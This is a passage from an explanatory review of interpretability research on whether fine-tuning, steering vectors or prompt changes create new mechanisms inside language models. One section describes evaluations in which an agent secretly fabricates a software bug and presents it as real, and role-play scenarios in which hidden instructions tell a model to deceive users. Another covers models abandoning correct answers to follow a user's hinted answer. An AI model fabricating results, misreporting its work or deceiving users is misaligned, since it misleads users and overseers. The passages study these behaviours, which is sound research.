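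The method also gave sensible results on a task in which pretrained models complete a sentence with the name that hasn't been repeated. Average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family but 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva couldn't determine why.

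Sun and Toneva explain that a tester using congruity sets the level by choosing which alterations to allow when making the variants, because this choice determines which differences count as irrelevant. The theory also assumes that the two models' outputs are close, since otherwise the models trivially have different interpretations. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would therefore require inputs on which its outputs have stayed nearly the same.

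### Naming the level of a change

Suppose someone retrains a modular-addition network with more attention and reports that its algorithm changed from Pizza to Clock. Whether they are right depends on what they are comparing.

| What one compares | Clock and pizza | What would show a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The answers | Same, when both have learned the task | A sum on which the answers differ |
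| The strategy across frequencies | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues | One network doesn't combine groups of possible answers |
| The steps within one frequency | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues, but largely shared in the trained networks, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | One network adds the angles and the other averages the points |

Researchers who claim that an algorithm has changed need to specify the level at which the claim applies, preferably before making the comparison. Otherwise, they can get the result they want by choosing a finer level until a change appears or a coarser one to avoid reporting any. An unrestricted alignment map gives them the same freedom. Once the level is fixed, the claim is no more subjective than any other claim about the network, as the measurements on the released "clock" network show.

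Once we name the level, we can also classify Edit A, which raised the toy network's threshold. The edit created a new algorithm if the threshold's value counts as part of the procedure at that level. Otherwise, it only changed a setting.

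## Does training that changes the outputs build a new mechanism or adjust an old one?

Most researchers who have compared a model before and after fine-tuning report that it still uses its old mechanism. However, many of them studied tasks the original model could already do. They also mean different things by "the same mechanism". Some mean the same attention heads, while others mean the same connections or the same intermediate variables.

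### A wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained a small transformer to count symbols in strings. In one version, the symbol to count was "a" in 99.9% of the counting examples. They then fine-tuned the model to count "b". In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding 1.

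A string with three a's and seven b's separates the two possibilities, because the shortcut gives 4 and counting b's gives 7. Models from these runs did badly on strings that broke the pattern, which suggests that they had learned the shortcut. They also still represented the number of a's, which a linear probe could read from the activations. After fine-tuning with small training steps, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make the model count a's again.

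Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper. The model now outputs $g(f(x))$ instead of $f(x)$, where $f$ is the old ability and $g$ is a small function that acts on its result. Here $f$ counts occurrences of a and $g$ adds 1. Edit A in the toy network was similar, since it kept the distance and changed only the threshold applied to it.

Further training on the original task brought the old ability back, but the speed of recovery is weaker evidence. Recovery took 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included many examples of b. In the 99.9% version it took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had started out counting b and had to learn to count a.

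A test on models that write children's stories has a cleaner baseline. The researchers fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one fine-tuned model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control model that saw no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the rate was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. Fine-tuning had reduced the twists without removing whatever the model needed to write them.

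### Tracking what is in the box

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied this question in a full-size language model, Llama-7B. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F" and so on) and end with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B names the right object 66% of the time. Two versions that developers had fine-tuned on arithmetic, rather than on this task, do so 82% of the time.

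In Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 attention heads matches the whole model's accuracy. Some heads find the queried box's position in the list, others pass this position on, and a last group retrieves the object at that position. To check this, the researchers patched in activations from a prompt about different boxes. If the correct object came third in that prompt, patching heads that carry position should make the model name the third object in the original list. Patching heads in the middle groups mainly had this effect.

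The same 72 heads, without any adjustment, scored 73% and 72% in the two arithmetic models, or 89% and 88% of the full models' scores. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. The old circuit with its new weights therefore did better than the entire original model.

Prakash and colleagues also patched between models, replacing activations in Llama-7B with those that an arithmetic model computes on the same prompt. Patching only the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models. This is good evidence that the models encode the information in compatible ways. It is weaker evidence about where the improvement arises, because the output of those heads contains the object, so the patch nearly supplies the answer. Patching the heads that pass on the position also helped, and this objection applies less to that result.

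When the researchers searched for the circuit from scratch in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including roughly the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced an existing mechanism. But *TuCo* (2025), which measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a given response, cites this study and the one by Jain and colleagues as cases where fine-tuning creates additional circuits. Both readings fit the data, because more than half the heads are new to the circuit but the intermediate variables are unchanged, as far as patching can detect.

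The measure in *TuCo* can't distinguish a new mechanism from an adjusted old one. It subtracts what the original layer would output from what the fine-tuned layer outputs on the same input. Almost any change to the weights produces a difference, whether or not the change amounts to a new circuit.

### Old parts, new connections

Training is unlikely to build a new mechanism in a model that already does the task fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore chose mathematical tasks that Pythia-1.4B did badly. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 16% to 92% at continuing number sequences and from 19% to 91% at finding least common multiples.

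At several points during LoRA training, researchers selected the 5% of connections with the largest estimated effect on the output. The share of connections that changed was two to three times the share of components that changed, and they concluded that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reorganising connections.

Part of that gap probably comes from the way circuits are built. A circuit keeps a head as long as it keeps at least one of the head's connections, so it can gain or lose many connections without losing a head. The changed connections were still useful for choosing which layers to give more trainable parameters. When Wang and colleagues gave more to the five layers where connections had changed most, accuracy on sums with numbers up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random.

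Whether a rewired circuit is a new mechanism depends on the variables its connections carry. Rewiring gave the network for two pairs new intermediate variables, whereas swapping the toy network's hidden units left its algorithm unchanged. Wang and colleagues measured the connections but not the variables, so their result could be either a new mechanism or a rearrangement of the old one.

| | Counting (Jain and colleagues) | Boxes (Prakash and colleagues) | Maths (Wang and colleagues) |
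|---|---|---|---|
| Components | A few neurons carry the change | Old 72 heads kept, about 100 added | Mostly kept |
| Connections | Not compared | Not compared separately | Changed two to three times as much as components |
| Intermediate variables | Old count kept, one step added | Same | Not tested |

Someone who counts components would say that the box-tracking mechanism grew considerably, and someone who compares variables would say that it stayed the same.

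### Following a hint

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) followed one behaviour through several stages of training. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, but switches to B when the prompt also contains "I think the answer is B". A common explanation is that human raters prefer agreement, so training on their preferences teaches models to agree. If that fully explained the behaviour, we would expect this training to have built the heads that carry the hint's effect.

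The researchers used four kinds of hint: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example that gives the same question a wrong answer. They patched one head at a time, using its values from the same question without the hint, and ranked the heads by how many switches this reversed. Then they patched the top eight heads together on held-out switches.

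This reversed 69% of the switches in Gemma-2-9B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 92% in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's figure may be slightly too high, since the researchers had also used a fifth of its test switches to select the heads. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In the two models where the researchers left out one kind of hint when choosing heads, the chosen heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches that hint caused, so the four kinds of hint share much of their mechanism. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight heads reversed only 44%.

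To test whether fine-tuning had built the behaviour into these heads, Gupta and colleagues took Tulu-3-8B, an open model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, and replaced the query and output weights of six important heads with the base model's. The supervised fine-tuned version followed the hint on 80% of test prompts before the replacement and 81% to 82% after it. Copying weights can change this rate, since putting the fine-tuned model's first 12 layers into the base model raised the base model's rate from 21% to 90%. The test shows that the difference isn't in the replaced weights, but the heads may still behave differently than they did in the base model, because they receive inputs from fine-tuned layers.

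This comparison depends heavily on the prompt format. In plain text, the base Llama-3.1-8B gave up 75% of its correct answers and Meta's fine-tuned version gave up 58%. In chat format, the figures were 0% and 48%. That looks as if fine-tuning created the behaviour, but the base model gets few questions right in chat format, so it has few correct answers to give up. Of six models tested in plain text, fine-tuning significantly lowered the rate in four. It raised the rate in OLMo-2-7B from 33% to 43%, but this increase wasn't significant when the researchers scored the generated text.

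### Two hundred examples and one direction

If the base model already follows hints in plain text, fine-tuning may only need to make it do so in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. It then followed hints on 86% to 94% of the test prompts. The supervised version of Tulu-3, trained on 939,000 examples, followed them on 80%. Intervening on the eight heads found earlier in Meta's model undid 54% to 73% of the new switches, while intervening on random heads undid at most 3%. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code also raised the rate, to between 81% and 91%, but intervening on the same eight heads undid only 37% to 58% of those switches.

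These percentages come from questions on which Meta's model switches, so they overstate how often the behaviour would occur on ordinary questions. Still, 50 training steps on unrelated text are unlikely to have built a new mechanism that happens to use largely the same heads.

Context alone produced part of the same effect. Eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%, and patching six heads undid about half of the switches those turns caused. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that the heads existed before fine-tuning, because every weight in that model comes from pretraining.

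The researchers also produced the behaviour with a single steering vector. They averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations at layer 12 on prompts without hints, then added it to the base model's activations at the last token. On 120 test items, the steered model followed the hint 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model and 18% for the base model with a random vector. But 45 of those items shared a question with an item used to compute the vector. The vector also failed to reproduce the fine-tuned model's accuracy on unhinted questions, which was 79%, compared with 40% for the steered model. These results don't show that fine-tuning itself works by adding a vector.

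### Swapping attention between training stages

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 have public versions from before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. In 12 of 13 comparisons, a hint raised the probability of the hinted option more after this stage than before it. The difference was usually between 0.01 and 0.12, and it was significant in 11 of the 12 after correction for multiple tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, where reinforcement learning had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion version.

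To find out what had changed, Gupta and colleagues replaced each version's attention patterns in six middle layers with those the other version computes on the same prompt, and left everything else alone. If reinforcement learning works by changing attention in those layers, the swap should make each version behave more like the other. It moved the hint's effect 72% to 73% of the way to the other version's in Tulu-3-8B, and 61% to 62% in OLMo-2-7B. The claim is about a specific part of the model, and a swap in either direction could have refuted it.

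The control results were less clear. The researchers had decided in advance that the middle layers should move the effect more than twice as far as any control set of layers. Tulu-3 did not meet this criterion, because random sets that included layer 17, which contains an important head for the behaviour, moved the effect by 63% to 74%. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model without that layer, and none moved the effect by 30% or more. But they had noticed the role of layer 17 on the same test questions, so the second round isn't fully independent. With two other kinds of hint, the swap moved 48% to 78% of the difference in the three cases with a measurable difference, while one random control in Tulu-3 reached 47%.

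Gupta and colleagues list 13 such rules that their results didn't meet. Another of them concerned the heads that attend most to the letter of the hinted option. Scaling up these heads' attention to the hint had part of the expected effect in OLMo-2 and none in Tulu-3. Attention to that letter is a poor measure of whether a head reads the hint, since the head may attend to it because the model is already about to choose that option. The middle layers clearly matter, but the experiments don't show that reinforcement learning acted only there.

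The circuit also matters much less outside multiple-choice questions. On open questions, patching it reversed 16% of Gemma-2-2b's switches and 7% of Llama's, where the best random set reached 5%. The researchers claim only that later training doesn't build the circuit they identified. That training may still have changed these heads or built another mechanism elsewhere.

### When the base model lacks the ability

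The best-controlled example of fine-tuning that changes the computation itself comes from the same experiments that produced the wrapper. The researchers had compiled a program for counting the letter "a" directly into a transformer's weights. Fine-tuning moved the model's attention from "a" to "b" only when the strings offered no shortcut and the training steps were ten times larger. Even then, the model may have kept its counting procedure and applied it to another symbol, in which case the variable would be new but not every step would be.

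Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits before and after models learned to write long solutions to mathematical problems. After distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, the circuit kept about two-thirds of its original attention heads and gained many others. Supervised fine-tuning also added heads steadily. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, added and removed a smaller number of heads as the reward changed. Park and colleagues concluded that GRPO mostly improves existing pathways.

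The researchers switched off some of the new heads to test whether they mattered. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score on a mathematics competition fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem in 30. In the 7-billion version, it rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Switching off about ten new heads after supervised fine-tuning often took scores close to zero. But switching off heads from a circuit for trivia questions did the same in the distilled 1.5-billion model. A collapse like that shows that the model depends on the heads, but it doesn't show that they perform a new kind of reasoning.

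The search method may also have made some heads look new. Park and colleagues traced each model's circuit on the opening words of its own solutions, with the other model's opening words as the contrast, so some heads may differ between the circuits because the texts differed.

Fine-tuning can change a model's circuits substantially even when it doesn't have to create a new ability. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked the estimated effect of each connection in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning. Connections involving attention shifted substantially even on a task where the model started with over 85% accuracy, and shifted more on tasks it hadn't mastered. The MLP blocks stayed relatively stable. These shifts aren't enough to show a new algorithm, because different heads may have come to perform the same function.

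*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) makes a stronger claim about Mistral-7B on the task of completing a sentence with the name that hasn't been repeated. It says some of the mechanisms it predicts for the fine-tuned model are absent from the base model, which hasn't fully learned the task. The predicted circuit does have more intermediate components than the one found in the base model. But that is weak evidence of absence, since a larger circuit can contain more parts doing the same thing, as the one with 175 heads did. A better test would be to identify a variable that the new mechanism uses and show that the base model doesn't compute it, even when the prompt format suits the base model.

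### Does the search decide the answer?

The box-tracking study applied two methods to the same models, and its results show how much the method matters. When tested in the arithmetic models, the old circuit recovered 88% to 89% of their accuracy, which suggests reuse. But this test can't reveal new heads, and a fresh search found a circuit in which more than half of the heads were missing from the old one. Gupta and colleagues' method has a milder form of this bias, since they looked for heads mainly in a band of middle layers covering about 40% of each model's depth.

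Searching for the circuit separately in each model has the opposite bias, because an unreliable search can make the model appear to have changed. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-3B before and after training on science questions. Supervised fine-tuning kept about 52% of the heads in the base circuit and reinforcement learning kept about 68%, so they concluded that reinforcement learning preserves more of the original mechanism.

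These circuits are so large that they would overlap a lot by chance. The base circuit contains 297 of the model's 576 heads, and the circuit after supervised fine-tuning contains about 265. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the base circuit on average, so 52% is only slightly better than chance. For reinforcement learning the chance level is 51%, and the overlap is more clearly above it. Either supervised fine-tuning replaced about half of the circuit's heads or the search doesn't reliably return the same ones. Repeating the search on the unchanged base model would help to tell which.

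Chen and colleagues compared circuits found from different samples of the same task and found that attention connections agreed less across samples than MLP connections did. They interpret this as a sign that the model's mechanism hasn't stabilized, but some of the change they saw in attention connections could be noise from the choice of examples.

The choice of examples can hide changes too. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), standard methods can merge several mechanisms into one circuit, and a circuit found on one variant of a task often fails on another. If a model has two mechanisms for a task and training shifts most inputs from one to the other, a search over all the inputs together might return the same circuit before and after fine-tuning.

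Another way to test for reuse is to vary the old mechanism and see whether the same fine-tuning has different effects. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) did this with small models that learned two copying tasks from different mixtures of training data. In models trained on a balanced mixture, restoring one component of the second layer was enough to recover both tasks, while models trained on an imbalanced mixture relied on different components for each. The researchers then trained the models to refuse one task. How often a model also refused the other task correlated with how specialised its circuits were. There would be little reason to expect that correlation if fine-tuning had built refusal from scratch.

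## How small an internal edit can reproduce or undo the new outputs?

Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning shows which parts changed, but not how much of that change the new outputs required. To find out, one can keep the old model's weights and look for the smallest internal edit that produces the new outputs. The simplest edit to try is adding the same vector to its activations on every input, like the steering vector that made a base model follow hints in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. If this is enough, the new outputs alone are no evidence that training built a new algorithm, so this test should come before any claim that it did.

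### What a constant can change

Edit A raises the toy network's threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, which has the same effect as adding −1 to $y$ on every input. Edit B makes the network compare $x_1$ with 2 instead of with $x_2$. No set of constants added to the inputs, the hidden units or $y$ can reproduce Edit B on every input, although adding −3 to $y$ reproduces it on (2,1) and (2,5). The original hidden units depend only on the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$, even after constants are added, so the network must give the same answer for (2,2) and (4,4). After Edit B, it outputs "same" for (2,2) and "different" for (4,4).

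In a language model, the effect of a constant depends on where one adds it. After the last layer, adding a vector $\delta$ to the final vector $h$ changes the logit of token $v$ to

$$z'_v=u_v\cdot(h+\delta)=z_v+u_v\cdot\delta$$

where $u_v$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Apart from a normalisation step that many models apply first, each token's logit moves by the same amount on every prompt.

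If a nonlinear step follows, adding the same constant can affect each input differently. Suppose we add −3 to $x_2-x_1$ just before the ReLU in $h_2$. For (2,1), $h_2$ stays at 0. For (2,4), it falls from 2 to 0, and for (2,9) it falls from 7 to 4. Attention is nonlinear too. Adding a constant $a$ to a head's queries changes its score for each position by $a\cdot k$, where $k$ is that position's key, so a constant can make the head attend to different words.

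*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* describes a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which the effect of a single steering vector differed greatly between inputs. For many behaviours, no layer or strength they tried worked. But they computed their vectors from differences between activations on contrasting prompts. Training a vector directly to produce the desired outputs is a stronger test of what adding a constant vector can do.

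### Reinforcement learning with one vector per layer

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all of a model's weights and trained one vector for each layer, which they added to the residual stream at every position. They trained the vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of these vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, for a total of about 131,000, or 0.0016% of the model's size.

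*Think small*, the group's poster, gives average scores on six maths benchmarks, including competition problems:

| Model | Before training | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
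| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

In six of the seven models, the vectors came within a point of full training. In the seventh, the Llama base model, they produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training.

The first version of the study used easier training problems and found larger gaps. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 79.9% with vectors, 85.4% with LoRA and 86.5% with full training. LoRA's correction depends on the input, so a constant vector was probably too simple for part of that task. But on the harder MATH problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B did better with vectors (51.4%) than with full training (44.5%). Sinii and colleagues tried only a narrow range of training settings, so different settings could explain some of the gaps in both directions.

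The models may also have learned less mathematics than the increases suggest. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.6% to 73.8% on GSM8K with vectors alone. The reward required the final answer to be in a marked box, so part of that increase probably came from learning to put the answer there.

Sinii and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills that the base model already has. They acknowledged that this depends on the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features, not create new ones. That assumption isn't true in general. For inputs of 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ is positive if either input is 1. Adding −1 inside the ReLU makes it positive only if both are, so adding a constant can change OR into AND. The scores support the more modest conclusion that the frozen weights already contained nearly everything needed to produce the better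 answers.

### What the trained vectors do

To see how such vectors work, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained them one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, the untrained Qwen model scored 14.3 on average and the fully trained one 43.8. The best vectors, in the middle layers, reached about 40. The last-layer vector reached 29.4, achieving about half the gain from full training.

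The last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When the researchers removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, the score rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the favoured opening was "Step", and the effect was smaller, though adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector when the decoder always took the top token.

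Their results include an even simpler baseline, in which the decoder takes the top token instead of sampling. This raises the untrained Qwen model's score from 14.3 to 24.8, which closes about a third of the gap to full training. In Llama, it raises the score from 11.7 to 21.5, which closes two-thirds of the gap to the fully trained model's 26.4. With this decoder, adding "To" gave Qwen another 10 to 11 points, for a total of about 35, or roughly 70% of the way to the fully trained model without any edit to the network. The comparison somewhat favours the untrained model because the trained one was still sampling, but it shows that much of an improvement in "reasoning" can come from the choice of tokens.

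The vector at the second-to-last layer can act through only one more layer, so the researchers added it at different points in that layer to find which part mattered. Adding it after the whole layer gave about the same score as the last-layer vector. Adding it after the attention heads but before the MLP kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. In Qwen, the rest of the gain came through one head's value path, which determines what the head copies rather than where it attends. So the vector worked mostly through the MLP and the unembedding, and hardly at all by changing where the heads attend.

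The middle-layer vectors, which gave the largest gains, are harder to explain. The shifts caused by early vectors were nearly at right angles to the vectors trained at later layers. This suggests that vectors at different depths work in different ways, rather than early vectors turning into later ones as they pass through the network.

The same constant can also have a different effect once the weights have changed. Vectors trained on the Llama base model gave the Instruct version 74% of the gain from its own vectors, but vectors trained on the Instruct version gave the base model 28% of the gain from its own. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* reports a similar failure to transfer between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a model with the same architecture that was trained on a reasoning model's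 outputs.

### When a constant is too simple

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) used constant vectors to imitate models already trained with reinforcement learning. They tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. One vector at each chosen layer recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks.

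Constants worked much less well when the model being imitated had been trained in other ways. When its outputs were further from the base model's, full training did best, followed by LoRA and then vectors. Because constants can fail, their success is informative. Their failure is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the correction must depend on the input, and LoRA can make such a correction without adding a new algorithm.

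Fixed vectors also did poorly in layers near the output. There, Cai and colleagues replaced the constant with

$$h'=h+b\,\sigma(a\cdot h)$$

where $b$ is a fixed direction and $\sigma(a\cdot h)$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to add for each token. The gate improved the score at all four late layers they tested. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant gate did not. In these layers the learned gate values were mostly close to 0 or 1, so the correction was either almost fully on or almost fully off. The change needed there is better described as a rule with a condition than as a constant.

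Several constants can also produce similar improvements. Cai and colleagues trained a set of vectors, then a second set perpendicular to the first, and so on. On a science benchmark, the model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. But when Sinii and colleagues tried this at two single layers in Qwen, neither perpendicular vector matched the original.

### Removing concepts that training added

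The reverse test is to remove something from the trained model and see whether the old outputs return. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, after an unusual kind of fine-tuning called counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers collected unfinished transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on tasks and ended each with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how its models should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the transcript and question alone. They trained it only on the reflection text, not on how to continue the task, and did not ask it to reflect in the later tests.

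One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. The model had to write a progress report, which a grader scored from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The other test had 100 role-play scenarios in which hidden instructions told the model to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. A score of 0 meant refusing and telling the user about the instructions, and 1 meant following them. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07 on the first test and from 0.38 to 0.05 on the second.

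To find out what carried the improvement, the researchers used a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the final residual stream at the same position and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by $J_\ell$ gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each vector is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. After the training, the vectors for words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active on the test prompts, before the model had written anything. The researchers selected the ethics and reflection words whose vectors had increased most in activity, 176 for the fabrication test and 63 for the deception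 test, and removed those vectors from the activations in the middle layers. They did the same to the untrained model as a control.

| Test | Untrained | Trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Fabrication, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Deception | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Deception, vectors removed | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

On the fabrication test, the removal eliminated most of the improvement and left the untrained model's score unchanged, which is good evidence that those representations carried the change. On the deception test, the removal reduced the difference between the two models by only about a quarter. The trained model's score worsened by 0.18, equal to more than half of the improvement, but the untrained model's score also worsened by 0.10, so part of the trained model's decline may be a side effect of the removal. According to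 Gurnee and colleagues, the rest of the improvement may depend on concepts missing from their list or on changes that the lens doesn't detect.

A stricter control would remove the same number of unrelated vectors from the trained model. The researchers chose the words on the same prompts they used for testing, so choosing them on a separate set would also help.

The finding is substantive, because the trained model could have remained honest after the removal. But it doesn't identify a new algorithm. Training may have supplied new content to steps the model already had. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), for example, replacing the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed a model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. The same steps presumably ran on a different country. If the pattern for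 "honest" works in the same way, removing it would undo the improvement even though training had changed none of the steps that use it.

### A small edit can select another procedure

It is tempting to infer that if a small edit reproduces the new outputs, the model's computation has hardly changed. A network with a switch shows why this doesn't follow:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|x_1-x_2|-100s\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|x_1-2|-100(1-s)\big)$$

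For inputs between 0 and 10, $y$ is $|x_1-x_2|$ when $s$ is 0 and $|x_1-2|$ when $s$ is 1. Changing $s$ from 0 to 1 therefore replaces the original toy network's procedure with Edit B's, which no constants could do in the smaller network. The edit can be this small only because the network already contains both procedures. But it makes a large change to the computation that determines the answer, which no longer depends on $x_2$.

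The experiments on language models don't establish that a switch of this kind exists. The gates that Cai and colleagues trained were close to fully on or fully off, but they controlled a correction, not a whole procedure. Swapping "France" for "China" changed what the model was reasoning about, but probably not how it reasoned. The possibility still matters when interpreting the maths results, because a base model might have several ways of approaching a problem, and a vector might make it use the more reliable one much more often. It could then be true both that training only amplified an existing skill and that the model now solves the problem by a different method.

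The size of the edit limits what training had to add to the base model. At 16 bits each, the 131,000 numbers in Llama's vectors take up about 262 kilobytes, roughly as much as the plain text of a short book. The improvement therefore did not require rewriting a large part of the model. But 262 kilobytes can hold more new content than one might expect from "0.0016%". The size of the edit also does not show what full training added beyond the tested abilities.

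### Reproducing an edit, undoing it and identifying it

An edit that reproduces the new outputs is sufficient for them. If removing a part brings back the old outputs, the new outputs depended on that part, which in this sense was necessary. Neither result shows that the edit matches what training did. In the toy network, constants can both reproduce and undo Edit B on the first two inputs below:

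| Input | Original | After Edit B | Original with 3 subtracted from $y$ | After Edit B with 1 added to $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | different | same | same | different |
| (2,5) | different | same | same | different |
| (4,4) | same | different | same | different |

The input (4,4) shows that Edit B did not lower $y$ by a fixed amount, though a tester who tried only (2,1) and (2,5) might conclude that it had.

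The maths vectors are evidence that a small edit can be enough to produce a high score. Since several perpendicular sets of vectors gave similar scores, a high score doesn't show that a particular set matches what full training changed. Cai and colleagues have some evidence for a closer match, because they obtained similar directions whether the model they imitated had been trained with LoRA or in full. But they fitted all the vectors to the same base model, so the similarity may partly reflect which directions are easiest to use in that model.

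One could test whether a vector and full training work in the same way by comparing the steered base model with the fully trained one on problems outside the benchmarks, especially those that only one of them solves. One could also patch intermediate quantities between the two models and check whether they have the same effects, or subtract the vector from the fully trained model. If the old answers don't return after the subtraction, full training either changed something else or built in enough redundancy to survive it.

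## When only the prompt changes, does the model reach its answer in a different way?

Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so any internal difference must be in the activations. There is always some difference, even if the two answers are identical, because different tokens start out as different vectors. The trivial claim that something inside the model changed is therefore true of every pair of different prompts, and can't explain why one of them works better.

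A substantive claim would be that changing the prompt changes which components the answer depends on, or which intermediate quantities the model computes. As with the edits to the toy network, one can be true without the other. The toy network's answer depends on $h_1$ for (2,1) and on $h_2$ for (1,2), but the network computes the distance in both cases.

### Rare words and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied only how common the words in a prompt were. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. The task is copying, whether the words are rare or common. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They then searched for a circuit three times per condition in five Pythia models,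 with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The search gives one connection at a time the value it would have without the repetition, and drops the connection if the output barely changes.

Most of the difference between circuits came from the search rather than the words. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared only 39% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 37%. The gap was 1 to 3 percentage points across the models, small but statistically reliable in every one. Circuits for rare words were larger in four of the five models.

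Do the connections that differ also do different work? The researchers took the core of connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared for only one band. If the added connections were specifically for rare words, they should mainly improve the copying of rare words. The score is

$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other bands}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the connections' own band}}$$

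In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The lowest efficiency, 0.81, came from the smallest model, which often fails at the task. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. Only about 1% of the band-specific connections appeared in all three searches, which suggests that the model has many interchangeable connections and the search picks some of them more or less by chance.

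The researchers repeated the test on subject-verb agreement, where the model had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun closer to the verb differed in number from the subject. Transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99.

They also replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answer, because the patch worked best in late layers, where the residual stream already contains the answer. The result mainly shows that the answer has the same format for rare and common words.

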